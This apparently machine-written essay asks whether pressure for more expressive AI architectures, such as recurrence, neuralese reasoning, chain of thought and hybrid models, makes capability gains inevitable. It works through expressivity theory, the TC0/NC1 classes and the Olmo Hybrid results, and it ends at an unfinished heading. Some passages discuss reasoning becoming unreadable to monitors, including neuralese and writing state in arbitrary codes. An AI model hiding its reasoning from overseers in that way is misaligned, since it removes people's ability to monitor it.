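# Whether pressure for more expressive AI models makes capability gains inevitable

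## The claim, and what "more expressive" means

In machine learning, the expressivity of a model family is the range of functions that models in that family can compute. A function here is any rule that takes an input to an output, such as a photograph to the word "cat", a chess position to a move, or half a sentence to the next word. Every model contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches for good values for them. A function falls within a family's expressivity if some setting of the parameters would compute it, whether or not training ever finds that setting.

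Essentially all of today's large language models share one design, the transformer. Theorists have shown, under standard assumptions, that some computations are beyond a transformer in a single pass over a text. More expressive designs exist, and one view in AI forecasting draws a strong conclusion from that. So long as researchers want more performance than current methods give, they will keep building more expressive models, and nobody will be able to stop the gains in capability. Written out, the argument has three premises:

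1. Researchers and companies want performance that current methods cannot give them (demand).
2. More expressive models supply that performance (supply).
3. Nothing reliably stops people from building those models (no brake).

Therefore capability gains are inevitable.

Different writers have put forward different parts of this claim. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that a transformer would become more powerful if its reasoning moved out of written text and into its internal activity. This is one form of the supply premise. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post written at the research group Aether, addresses the absence of a brake ("neuralese" is reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers, without words). Its author thinks AI companies are unlikely to forgo a much more capable kind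 of model for long just to keep its reasoning readable. A commenter under the post expects every AI company to adopt such models as soon as they are meaningfully more capable and their immediate behavioral problems are down to the usual level. After giving six arguments for a transition and seven against, the author still had no confident opinion.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how this works. The model converts each token into a list of numbers. A layer takes the lists for all positions in the text and returns a new list for each one, using a mechanism called attention that lets each position use information from the positions before it. The next layer does the same with the new lists. After the last layer, the model uses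 the list at the final position to choose a new token. One run through the layers, which produces one token, is called a forward pass. The model then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

The number of layers stays the same however hard the question is. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, has 94 layers with five successive operations in each. That makes 470 steps for every token.

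There are two broad ways around this limit. One is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning as text before it answers, and every token it writes becomes input to later passes. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey results showing that transformers with this ability are strictly more powerful than those without it. The other is recurrence, which feeds the model's internal numbers back into the model for further computation without first turning them into words. Mozer and colleagues write the basic form as *s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where the new state depends on the previous state and the latest input. Someone following a ball under three shuffled cups does roughly this, updating the ball's position at each swap. Recurrence can run from one token to the next, or in depth, where the model repeats some of its layers before it produces a token. A transformer with recurrence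 in depth is called a looped transformer.

A recurrent connection can carry much more information than a written token. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries about 17 bits, roughly the size of one of the model's internal numbers. The internal state at each position holds thousands of those numbers. This is a large part of why people expect recurrence to help, but the extra information may not be useful, and someone who favors text could argue that tokens preserve the distinctions that matter.

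Performance also needs a measure, and a common one for language models is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text it has not seen; lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a language with three words, red, blue and green, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, as if it were choosing blindly among three options every time. A second model gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, so it assigns the whole text a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.04096. Because the text has five words, we take the fifth root, about 0.53, and divide one by it to get a perplexity of about 1.89. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity instead, called "loss". Models with lower perplexity usually do better at real tasks, but Jurafsky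 and Martin warn that an improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in the other. A more expressive model with lower perplexity may therefore not be noticeably better to use.

### The smallest example: exclusive-or

The difference between what a model can compute and what training can find is visible in a network small enough to check by hand. A perceptron, a unit that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or is a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

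Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant *b*. Each of the four possible inputs sets a condition, as the course slides *Limitations & Breakthroughs* lay out:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so *b* < 0.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ + *b* ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ + *b* ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≥ 0. Since *b* is negative, removing one *b* from that sum makes it larger, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must be above zero, but the last condition requires it to be below zero. No setting of the weights satisfies all four conditions, so more data or a faster computer will not help.

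Adding a hidden layer of two units between the inputs and the output removes the obstacle. One hidden unit outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 (both weights 1, constant −0.5), and the other outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 (both weights 1, constant −1.5). The output unit gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, with a constant of −0.5.

| Inputs | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Output |
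|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding a hidden layer increases expressivity in the strict sense, because networks with one can represent a function, exclusive-or, that a single perceptron can't. The pressure described in the forecasting argument is also real here, since anyone who needs exclusive-or has to use something other than a single perceptron.

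A person can choose those weights by hand, but it took much longer to develop a good way to find them automatically. When Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their analysis of the perceptron's limits in 1969, nobody had a broadly effective way to train networks with hidden layers, according to the course notes *Breaking Through*. The more expressive model therefore existed on paper but was of little practical use for the next seventeen years. Backpropagation, the method that caught on, works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their account of it in 1986. Their small network needed about 558 sweeps through the four cases to learn exclusive-or, and it got stuck in only about two of several hundred attempts, according to *XOR*, a web page on the experiment.

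### Trainability and efficiency

Trainability is whether training finds a good setting of the parameters, given that one exists. Yang (2025) separates this from expressivity in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*, writing that a single hidden layer is enough "to represent (not learn)" an arbitrarily close approximation of any function. If expressivity alone produced capability, AI researchers would not have needed networks with more than one hidden layer.

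Modern networks have the same problem. *Mind The Gap* (2025) discusses neural compilation, a technique that writes a known algorithm directly into a network's parameters and so proves that a good setting exists. Ordinary training often fails to find such settings, even for fairly simple problems. It also learns shallow algorithms, whose steps can run in parallel, more easily than deep ones, whose steps must run in order. This is a problem for the supply premise, because long chains of ordered steps are what recurrent designs add. Mozer and colleagues, who favor recurrence, similarly note that proving a modest number of layers suffices for certain tracking problems shows only that a solution can be constructed, and leaves open whether a network would learn it. Even a network that trains well can fail on examples it has not seen, so *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search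 with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021) treats generalization as a separate property from expressivity and trainability.

Efficiency refers to how much computing power, data and time this takes. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic trade-off between how much a model can express and how quickly it can process its training text. A design that could exactly solve every problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and routing puzzles with no known fast solution, could not process text efficiently if, as most researchers assume, no fast solution exists. Even a design limited to problems that ordinary computers solve in reasonable time would probably have to process long texts one step at a time, whereas modern training is fast because it handles all positions at once.

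Chain of thought also makes a transformer more expressive but less parallel, as William Merrill explains in a tutorial included in *Theory of Neural Language Models*, a report by Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues on a 2025 seminar. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, parallel training has so far mattered more in practice than expressive forward passes. The post adds that companies rarely let a training run go beyond six months, and a deeper pass takes longer, so the model gets through fewer examples in that time.

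Merrill and colleagues adopt a principle close to the supply premise. Their "Expressivity Thesis" is that designers should make an architecture as expressive as they can while keeping it trainable and scalable. People making the forecasting argument tend to leave out that last condition. With it included, the supply premise covers only designs that are both trainable and scalable, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given design is.

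### What would count against the premises

Demand is the easiest premise to grant, but it could fail if ordinary transformers keep improving fast enough that developers have little reason to go to the trouble of adopting a new architecture. If companies kept meeting their goals with transformers for a long time, that would be evidence against the premise.

The right test of the supply premise is to compare two models trained on the same data with the same computing budget, one more expressive than the other. The premise is in doubt if the more expressive model does no better, or does better only on puzzles that researchers built to need its extra expressiveness. It is also in doubt if the new design trains so slowly that a plain transformer with the same budget does just as well. Comparing two companies' products is little help, because they differ in size, data and much else.

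A counterexample to the no-brake premise would be a developer, or a whole field, that knew it could have the extra performance but went without it for years because of a norm, a law or its own decision. A company that drops a recurrent model because training was too slow doesn't qualify, since its reason was efficiency rather than restraint. A pause of some weeks before the same work resumes doesn't qualify either, since almost everyone who holds the no-brake view accepts that people can stop for a while.

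### Eventually, soon, or everyone

The word "inevitable" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that somebody will eventually build more expressive models and get more capability out of them. This reading is the hardest to refute, because however many years pass without it happening, it could still happen later. Only evidence of a deep obstacle would count against it, such as strong grounds for thinking that nobody can train these models at a useful scale, or decades of restraint despite real temptation to build them. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points to thirty years of known difficulty in training recurrent networks and infers that an easy fix would have turned up by now. That history is a fair reason to expect the work to be hard, but only weak evidence that it will never succeed.

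A stronger reading is that capability gains will come soon, which nobody can test without a date. Someone who declared in 1969 that networks with hidden layers would soon succeed would have been badly wrong, even though the networks did eventually succeed. For people who want time to work on safety, a ten-year delay may be most of what they are asking for, so an argument that shows only that the gains will come eventually gives them no reason to give up.

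The strongest reading is that every leading developer will adopt a more expressive design, as the commenter under the Aether post predicted. A single leading company that didn't and still kept its position would refute it. One company's adoption could establish the "eventually" part of the claim without establishing the "everyone" part. A commenter on another post, *Features that current AIs don't have that future AIs will have*, objected to treating neuralese as an "immutable inevitable event" when AI companies could agree among themselves to ban it. They plausibly could, but this isn't evidence against the no-brake premise until some group of companies makes such an agreement and keeps to it.

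### Capability can rise without new expressivity

Capability gains can also come from sources other than greater expressiveness. Merrill and colleagues report that Olmo 3 7B, a transformer with about seven billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 23.3 on a set of mathematics tests after its main training run and 59.8 after a further stage of training on a different mix of data, with the architecture unchanged. Replacing three quarters of its attention layers with more expressive recurrent ones raised the score after the main run from 23.3 to 27.0. Larger models also do better. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo transformer reached a loss of 2.02, against 2.14 for the seven-billion-parameter model with the recurrent layers, on about the same amount of text but with more than four times the compute.

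The argument can fail even if capability keeps growing. If every developer stayed with plain transformers permanently, whether by law or by preference, better data, more chips and better training could still improve performance. Rising benchmark scores therefore support the argument only if someone can trace the rise to added expressivity.

A bigger transformer is more expressive in a loose sense, since it has more parameters and can compute functions that a smaller one cannot. But if that is all "more expressive" means, the argument says only that people will build bigger models. Theorists instead treat the number of layers as a constant, whatever its value, and ask which problems a design can solve as its input grows without limit. By that standard, the small and large Olmo transformers belong to the same class, and the model with recurrent layers belongs, under standard conjectures, to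 a larger one.

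## How transformers replaced recurrent networks, and what written reasoning added

Before 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network read a text one word at a time and summarized what it had read in a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updated after every word. OpenAI was scaling up recurrent networks around that time, and its chief scientist describes that work in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) as a precursor to the GPT models. Within a few years almost everyone had switched to transformers, which are less expressive than recurrent networks in one important way. This complicates the forecasting argument, because researchers wanted more performance and got it from a design that gave up some of what the old one could compute.

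### Why recurrent networks train slowly

A language model learns by predicting each word of a text from the words before it. To predict word 1,000, a recurrent network needs its summary of the first 999 words, which it can compute only from its summary of the first 998, and so on back to the start. A text of 1,000 words therefore takes about 1,000 steps that must happen in order. The chips that train AI models are fast because they do thousands of small calculations at the same time, so processing one text step by step leaves most of their capacity idle. Researchers could process many texts at once, but memory limited how many, and each text still took 1,000 steps.

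Recurrent networks were also hard to train on long texts. Backpropagation has to trace each error back through every step, and over hundreds of steps the error signal tends to shrink toward zero or grow extremely large. According to Mozer and colleagues, such difficulties had already dampened enthusiasm for recurrent networks in the 1990s.

The full text is available during training, so a transformer can process all positions together in each layer instead of one after another. A mask keeps each position from using words that come later. A transformer with 24 layers needs 24 rounds of processing whether the text has 100 words or 1,000. This does not reduce the total arithmetic. Comparing every position with every other takes work that grows with the square of the text's length, though most of that work can happen at once.

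Apart from speed, transformers have the advantage of keeping a record of every earlier position, which they can consult when a detail turns out to matter. A recurrent network instead condenses the text into a summary as it reads, and it cannot recover whatever the summary leaves out.

### The 2017 translation results

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They tested it on translation and scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a machine translation's wording matches human translations. The table compares their English-to-German figures with those for the recurrent system Google had published the year before. An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models.

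| System | BLEU, English to German | Training cost (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system, one model | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Google's recurrent system, ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, smaller version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The smaller transformer beat the recurrent ensemble using about 1/55 of the computation, after twelve hours of training on eight chips. The larger one trained for three and a half days and scored 41.8 BLEU on English-to-French translation. The systems differed in more than recurrence, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from removing it. Still, such a large reduction in computation gave researchers a strong reason to switch to transformers.

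### Five cups and a list of swaps

A task with five cups illustrates what they gave up. Cups A to E start in order in positions 1 to 5, and someone reads out a list of swaps, such as swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 5. The task is to give the final arrangement. Anyone with enough patience can do it, however long the list is, by moving the cups one swap at a time.

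A transformer that worked this way in a single forward pass would run out of layers. Information in a transformer moves only upward through the layers, so the arrangement after each swap has to appear at a higher layer than the previous arrangement. Mozer and colleagues describe the tracked state as climbing through the model until no layers are left. At one swap per layer, a 94-layer model would fail at the 95th swap.

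A quicker method is to merge two neighboring swaps in the list into a single rearrangement, which doesn't require knowing where any of the cups are. For example, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 5 always sends the cup in position 1 to position 5, the one in position 2 to position 1, and the one in position 5 to position 2. If a model merges all the neighboring pairs at the same time, the list becomes half as long, and the model can then repeat the process. A list of 1,000 swaps takes ten rounds of merging and a list of a million takes twenty. The number of rounds grows very slowly as the list gets longer, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

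Some tracking puzzles have a shortcut that avoids even this. If the only event is someone flipping a light switch, a model can count the flips and check whether the total is odd, which takes the same few stages for any number of flips. More complicated shortcuts of fixed depth exist for four cups. Nobody has found one for five cups, and most theorists think none exists. Shuffles of four objects have a mathematical property called solvability that shuffles of five lack, which is also why fifth-degree equations have no general formula like the one for quadratics.

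### TC⁰, NC¹ and the parallelism tradeoff

Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how many steps have to happen in order. Two classes of problems matter for the cups:

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input gets. A gate may take any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote. The number of gates may grow with the input, but only as fast as some fixed power of its length.
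- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Merging swaps in pairs is a method of this kind.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. TC⁰ is far from trivial, since it includes multiplying, dividing and sorting numbers (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*). In the 1980s David Barrington proved that working out a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. The problem is just as hard if only swaps are allowed, because any rearrangement of five cups can be made with at most four swaps. A fixed-depth method for the cups would therefore give one for every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

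William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that transformers fall within TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how such proofs work. The theorist builds an equivalent small circuit for each operation in a layer, then joins these circuits together. The majority gates are necessary because attention averages over the whole text. Each layer's circuit has a fixed depth and the number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer can track the five cups through lists of every length in a single forward pass.

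The proof assumes that the count of digits in each number inside the model grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to count positions and take averages. With a fixed number of digits, transformers are limited to an even smaller class of problems, which excludes taking a majority vote. Conversely, Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can solve everything in TC⁰ if the lists of numbers inside them can grow with the text, so TC⁰ is close to an exact description of what transformers can do.

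Merrill and Sabharwal thought that the limit came from the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train. They speculated that any equally parallel design would have similar limits, an idea they named the parallelism tradeoff in their paper's title. S4 and Mamba fit the pattern. Both are recurrent in form, but their inventors restricted the recurrence so that training could run in parallel, and Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal later placed them in TC⁰ as well. The tradeoff is probably less strict than this suggests, because NC¹ methods are also highly parallel, and some newer recurrent layers, including those in today's hybrid models, can track the cups and still train efficiently.

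### The conjecture was still open in November 2026

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in 2026, but apparently not this one. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, both from November 2026, still treat the difference as a conjecture.

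The 2026 complexity result that sounds closest is Anthropic's proof, also from November, that the classes VP and VNP are different. It concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow calls it the field's most important result of the year so far, but explains that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, because circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary ones. OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated mathematics in October. Fortnow's index of it in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists forty groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none has a title about TC⁰ or NC¹. Older methods of proving limits on circuits fail against TC⁰ for reasons that Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained in the 1990s.

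If the classes turned out to be equal, it would matter less for AI than one might think. Some fixed-depth circuit could track the cups, but a transformer that did the same might be impractically large, and training might never produce it.

### Why real models fail on short lists

The theorem is about lists that grow without limit, so it does not explain why a model with dozens of layers gets a list of fifty swaps wrong. Merging those swaps in pairs would take only six rounds. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* also warns against using the theorem to explain errors on particular inputs.

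The better explanation is that training does not find the merging method. Trained models tend to pick up shortcuts that work for lists as long as the ones in training and fail on longer ones. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested this by training different designs directly on four kinds of tracking, which correspond to things a programmer can do with a variable:

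- set it once and never change it
- replace its value with a new one
- update it from its own old value, as in adding 5 to *x*
- swap it with another variable, which is the cups problem

Models with recurrent layers handled the first three at lengths far beyond those in training, and had limited success at longer lengths on the fourth. Plain transformers did not generalize even on the first, and on swaps they failed even at the lengths they had trained on. What models learn in training therefore reflects the difference in expressivity, but only loosely, because transformers failed at easy kinds of tracking that they can do in theory.

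State tracking also comes up in ordinary conversation. Mozer and colleagues asked a fast version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number from 1 to 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60 and then to 41, but "higher" to 70. No number fits those answers. To stay consistent, the model only had to keep track of the range its earlier answers left open, even if it had never picked a number.

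### How a recurrent network follows the cups

A recurrent network keeps the current arrangement and changes it at each swap, so a longer list takes more steps but no more layers. *Yggdrasil* (2026) gives a construction simple enough to check by hand. Let the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 stand for cups A to E. The layer multiplies its stored numbers by a small grid of zeros and ones that puts them in the new order:

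- At the start the row is −2, −1, 0, 1, 2.
- After the swap of positions 1 and 2 it is −1, −2, 0, 1, 2.
- After the swap of positions 2 and 5 it is −1, 2, 0, 1, −2.

The layer stores the difference between this row and the starting row, so that it can begin from zero. After the second swap, that difference is 1, 3, 0, 0, −4. Because the five numbers in the row are all different, the stored values always identify the arrangement. The stored values are also small whole numbers, so no rounding error builds up, and the method is exact for a list of any length.

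Recurrence alone does not guarantee that a model can track state, and Mozer and colleagues note that the most popular form of recurrence cannot. The ability depends on which updates the designers allow. Swapping two numbers leaves their sum the same and reverses the sign of their difference, so a layer whose updates can shrink stored values but never reverse their sign cannot perform a swap directly. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet that can do every kind of tracking with a finite number of states if its updates can reverse signs.

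The move to transformers gave up some expressivity in exchange for cheaper training. Transformers did gain one ability, since they can look up any part of a text, while a recurrent network with a fixed-size summary cannot repeat back an arbitrarily long one. But on problems like the cups, researchers accepted a weaker design because they could train far more of it for the same money, and capability rose anyway. This matters for the supply premise because it shows that developers will trade expressivity away when something else is worth more. If the forecasting argument fully explained how the field develops, transformers would not have replaced recurrent networks.

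### Writing the arrangement down

A transformer can also solve the cups problem without any change to its design, by writing. After each swap it writes the new arrangement as text:

| Swap | Written arrangement |
|---|---|
| start | A B C D E |
| positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| positions 3 and 4 | C E D B A |
| positions 1 and 5 | A E D B C |
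| positions 2 and 4 | A B D E C |

To produce any line of this table, the model only has to find the previous line and the next swap, then exchange two letters. That takes a few layers, whether it is writing line 1 or line 1,000. The arrangement still passes up through the layers during each forward pass, but the model then writes it out as tokens, which are fed back into the first layer on later passes. The written text therefore stores the current arrangement, as the stored numbers do in a recurrent network.

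Writing out the reasoning adds slow, sequential work when the model is used. To follow a list of 1,000 swaps, the model has to write 5,000 letters one after another, where a recurrent network would have updated five numbers 1,000 times. Most of training avoids this delay, because when a worked solution is already in the training text, the computer can train on all its lines in parallel. Chain of thought therefore leaves the step-by-step work until after the expensive first stage of training, which is a large part of why it fitted so easily into the way companies were already building models.

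Mozer and colleagues consider written reasoning a poor substitute for recurrence. People work out what an ambiguous word means without deliberating, and the researchers think a model should be able to do the same without writing out its reasoning. A model may also fail to use what it wrote. In another round of the guessing game, a version of Gemini 3 with reasoning turned on wrote that it had chosen 42, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

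### How much each amount of writing adds

Several theorems relate what a transformer can compute to how many reasoning tokens it may write. The summary below follows Kolaitis and Sengupta. In it, *n* is the length of the input, and the numbers inside the model have the limited precision described above.

| Reasoning tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
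| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Every problem that a computer can solve in time proportional to *n*, including the cups, and none that need more than about *n*² |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can solve |

A few words of reasoning do not help in this sense. For a list of 1,000 swaps, the base-2 logarithm of the length is about ten, and writing ten tokens leaves the transformer in the same class as before. To get past TC⁰, the transformer needs to write a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list, such as one short line per swap. Like the earlier results, this one assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

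The proofs for larger amounts work by having the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which moves back and forth along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. A transformer has no tape, so it writes a log of every step instead. To find out which symbol the machine is looking at now, it does three things:

1. It adds up all the past movements in the log to get the machine's current position.
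2. It searches the log for the last time the machine was at that position.
3. It reads what the machine wrote there.

Attention is good at all of these, and together they turn a model with a fixed number of layers into a general-purpose computer. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that two layers are enough to carry out any circuit whose size is a fixed power of *n*, given enough written steps.

Some of these theorems assume an idealized form of attention that gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the rest. The amount of text required also grows quickly. A method that needs *n*² steps takes a million tokens for an input of 1,000, about four times the 256,000-token context window that Kolaitis and Sengupta use as an example. The jump from no written reasoning to one line per event is probably the part of the table that matters most in practice.

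### Whether training finds the written method

Huang and colleagues proved in a small case that training can find the written method. They studied a single-layer transformer trained in the ordinary way, by small repeated corrections, on puzzles in which each line changes a state. The model learns to solve these puzzles by writing out the intermediate states. Some of them are as hard as the five cups, so if the conjecture holds, no transformer can solve them in general without writing.

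With this method, training on short lists is enough for much longer ones when exactly one action leads from any state to any other. Following the whole row of cups meets this condition, because only one rearrangement turns a given row into another. Following a ball under one cup is harder, because 24 rearrangements move the ball from position 2 to position 4. In puzzles of that kind, many lines look relevant when only one is, so the model's attention spreads across them and what it has learned holds only for lists a few times longer than those in training.

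Huang and colleagues also proved that a model can get past this limit by training on its own work. The model solves lists of a certain length, trains on those solutions, can then solve lists twice as long, and repeats the process. In their experiments, after several rounds the model did as well on the hard puzzles as on the easy ones. These results cover only one-layer models and artificial puzzles, so they show that a model can learn the written method through training, but not how reliably a large model will. Still, few proposals for more expressive models include any proof about training.

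### From mid-2023 to o1-preview

Researchers were using written reasoning before most of this theory existed. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt contained a few examples with the steps worked out. Those models were imitating reasoning that people had written, and nobody had trained them to reason well. Reasoning models get that training through reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers.

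Pachocki dates OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023, from a research project known internally as RLSlow. The results made the team confident that it could scale up this kind of training and get models to form their own chains of thought. Pachocki recalls spending that night at the office with a colleague, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes.

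OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Users could not see its full reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained that developers had to pay for reasoning tokens they could not read. Pachocki explains that the main purpose of hiding the chain of thought was to protect it from pressure to look good, so that it would remain useful for monitoring the model. A secondary purpose was to stop others from training their own models on it.

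There is little sign that OpenAI built reasoning models to get around the limits of TC⁰. Pachocki attributes progress in AI mainly to computing power and regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. Reasoning models gave OpenAI a productive new use for more computing power, and the added expressivity was a by-product.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from expressivity, because writing out steps makes problems easier to learn. Huang and colleagues mention earlier proofs that transformers can learn, with written steps, to tell whether a list contains an odd number of ones, even though this problem is in TC⁰ and in principle needs no written steps. A model could also benefit from breaking a hard problem into familiar pieces, abandoning an approach, and checking its answer, even on problems that one forward pass could in theory solve. Reasoning models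 are good evidence that developers will adopt a more expressive way of using a model when it performs better, but weaker evidence that expressivity caused the improvement.

The expressivity that the field gave up in 2017 came back as text that people can read, for reasons that had little to do with the theory. Companies already had models that had learned from human writing, and the easiest way to get more steps out of them was to let them write more. The theorems require only that some symbols go back into the model. In the cups problem, a transformer could use a different arbitrary mark for each of the 120 possible arrangements instead of a row of letters. It would track the cups just as well, but readers would have to work out the code to tell where the cups were.

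## Olmo Hybrid: whether more expressive layers improve real training

Another way to get back what transformers gave up is to build a hybrid model, which combines a transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers that carry a running summary of the text. In April 2026, Merrill and colleagues ran roughly the test needed to assess the supply premise. They trained Olmo Hybrid, a hybrid with seven billion parameters, and compared it with the Olmo 3 transformer of about the same size. The hybrid learned more from the same amount of text, but it is much harder to say whether greater expressivity was the reason.

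### Recurrence that can train in parallel

Linear recurrent layers avoid the slow, word-by-word training of older recurrent networks by restricting the updates. If a layer stores a single number *h*, it can only update it by replacing *h* with *ah* + *b*, where the layer computes *a* and *b* from the current word. Two updates in a row give *a*₂(*a*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂, which equals (*a*₂*a*₁)*h* + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂). This has the same form as a single update, so a computer can merge neighboring updates in pairs before *h* is available, just as one can merge neighboring swaps of cups.

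The restriction can also remove the layer's advantage over a transformer. In Mamba, each stored number has its own multiplier between 0 and 1, so computing the final state takes only long products and sums of ordinary numbers. TC⁰ circuits can compute those, which is why Mamba is in the same class as a transformer.

Mamba has trouble even with the light switch, where the task is only to tell whether the number of flips is odd. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) explains why. If every flip applies the same update and the multiplier is not negative, the stored number either settles or keeps growing until the computer runs out of digits, so after enough flips the layer can no longer tell odd from even. If each flip instead multiplies the number by −1 and adds 1, the number goes 0, 1, 0, 1 for as long as the flips continue.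 Grazzi and colleagues trained layers of this kind on lists of up to 40 items and tested them on lists of up to 256. Allowing multipliers down to −1 raised their score from chance to perfect.

Swapping cups also requires updates that mix the stored numbers, which the DeltaNet family of layers can do. Suppose a layer stores 3 and 7. In the original DeltaNet, the strongest update of this kind replaces both numbers with their average, 5, so the original order is lost. If the update can go twice as far, the result is 7 and 3, which is a swap. An eigenvalue is the factor by which an update multiplies a quantity like the difference between these numbers. Here it changes from 0 to −1, which explains the "negative eigenvalues" in the paper's title. In the layer's formula, this means doubling one number.

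Grazzi and colleagues trained modified models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found no loss of stability or speed. The modified models did about as well as the originals on general text, and the modified DeltaNet had better perplexity on code and mathematics.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* later qualified the theory. The proof that layers without negative eigenvalues cannot follow the light switch assumes exact multiplication, and some of these layers can follow it if the computer rounds in the right way. Negative eigenvalues still helped with swaps. After training on swaps, models with negative eigenvalues handled lists about ten times longer than those in training, while models without them got worse as soon as the lists exceeded the training length.

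### Code that needs both kinds of layer

Some problems need both the state tracking of recurrent layers and attention's ability to look up details, as in this short program:

```
bits = [0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1]
a, b = 4, 2
a, b = b, a
print(bits[a])
```

The third line swaps *a* and *b*, so *a* is now 2. Python counts from zero, so the program prints the third bit, 0. Without the swap, it would print 1. Merrill and colleagues study a version with five variables, a long list of swaps and a long list of bits. A hybrid can follow the swaps with its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention. Merrill and colleagues prove that neither a transformer nor a recurrent network alone can solve the problem at every length. The proof for the transformer assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

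They also trained small models on each part of the problem and on the combination. The table gives accuracy at the hardest setting, with 128 updates, 128 bits, or both. Guessing would score about 20% on the first task and 50% on the others.

| Task | Transformer | Recurrent only | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the variables | 23% | 100% | 100% | 36% |
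| Look up a bit | 96% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Do both | 54% | 64% | 100% | 57% |

These results come from the best of several training runs for each design, and the training programs for the first and third tasks often included lines that revealed the current values. The results therefore show that a hybrid can learn the method with help, but not that it would learn it from ordinary text.

### How closely the two large models matched

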